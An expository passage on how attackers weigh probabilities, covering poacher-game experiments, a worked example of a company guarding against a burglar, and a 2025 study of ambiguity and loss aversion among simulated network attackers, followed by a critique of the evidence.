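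Later experiments used a game with several rounds in which volunteers played poachers. When researchers fitted the weighted sum, the weight on guards was positive, as if the volunteers were attracted to them, although they mostly attacked targets with moderate or low protection. After adding a probability weighting function, the researchers found that the volunteers underweighted low and medium probabilities of meeting a guard and overweighted high ones. Households choosing deductibles, by contrast, seemed to overweight small probabilities, as people do in prospect theory. The volunteers also tended to return to the kinds of target where they had succeeded and avoid those where they had failed. This is consistent with expected utility if they were learning how well each kind was guarded.

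If burglars distort probabilities like this, the company can exploit it. Suppose the burglar replaces each probability p with p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 30% into 16% and 70% into 84%. He will then prefer the office even if the company guards the warehouse only 59% of the time, so the company's loss falls from 2.67 to about 2.35. But if he weighs probabilities correctly, he will go to the warehouse and the loss will be about 3.3. If the company ignores his psychology when it plans its defence, its loss never exceeds 2.67.

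Skilled hackers may choose differently from volunteers in a game, and their odds are less clear. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones that Ellsberg showed with his urns. They used data from three experiments, each with 19 or 20 participants, who attacked a simulated company network of about 40 machines over two eight-hour sessions. A language model turned the participants' notes and the network logs into sequences of actions. A second program then estimated, for each action, the probability that the attacker was ambiguity-averse. It treated choosing a safe, familiar option as a sign of aversion when a less certain one might have yielded more.

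The analysis covered 1,583 actions by 29 people. The average estimate was 0.21 for ambiguity aversion, compared with 0.44 from an existing model of loss aversion. The ambiguity model gave an estimate above one half for 15% of actions, mostly when attackers were exploring the network, and the loss-aversion model never did. Carney and colleagues conclude that loss aversion currently explains the behaviour better. They suggest that ambiguity mattered little because nobody risked being caught. They describe their model's settings as exploratory.

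The evidence for either preference is weak. The two programs use different scales that nobody has calibrated, so a higher average does not show that a model explains more. An attacker may also prefer a familiar tool because he thinks it more likely to work, as expected utility would predict. To separate this from ambiguity aversion, an experiment would have to offer hackers the same prize at known and unknown odds, as Ellsberg did. None of these studies has done so.
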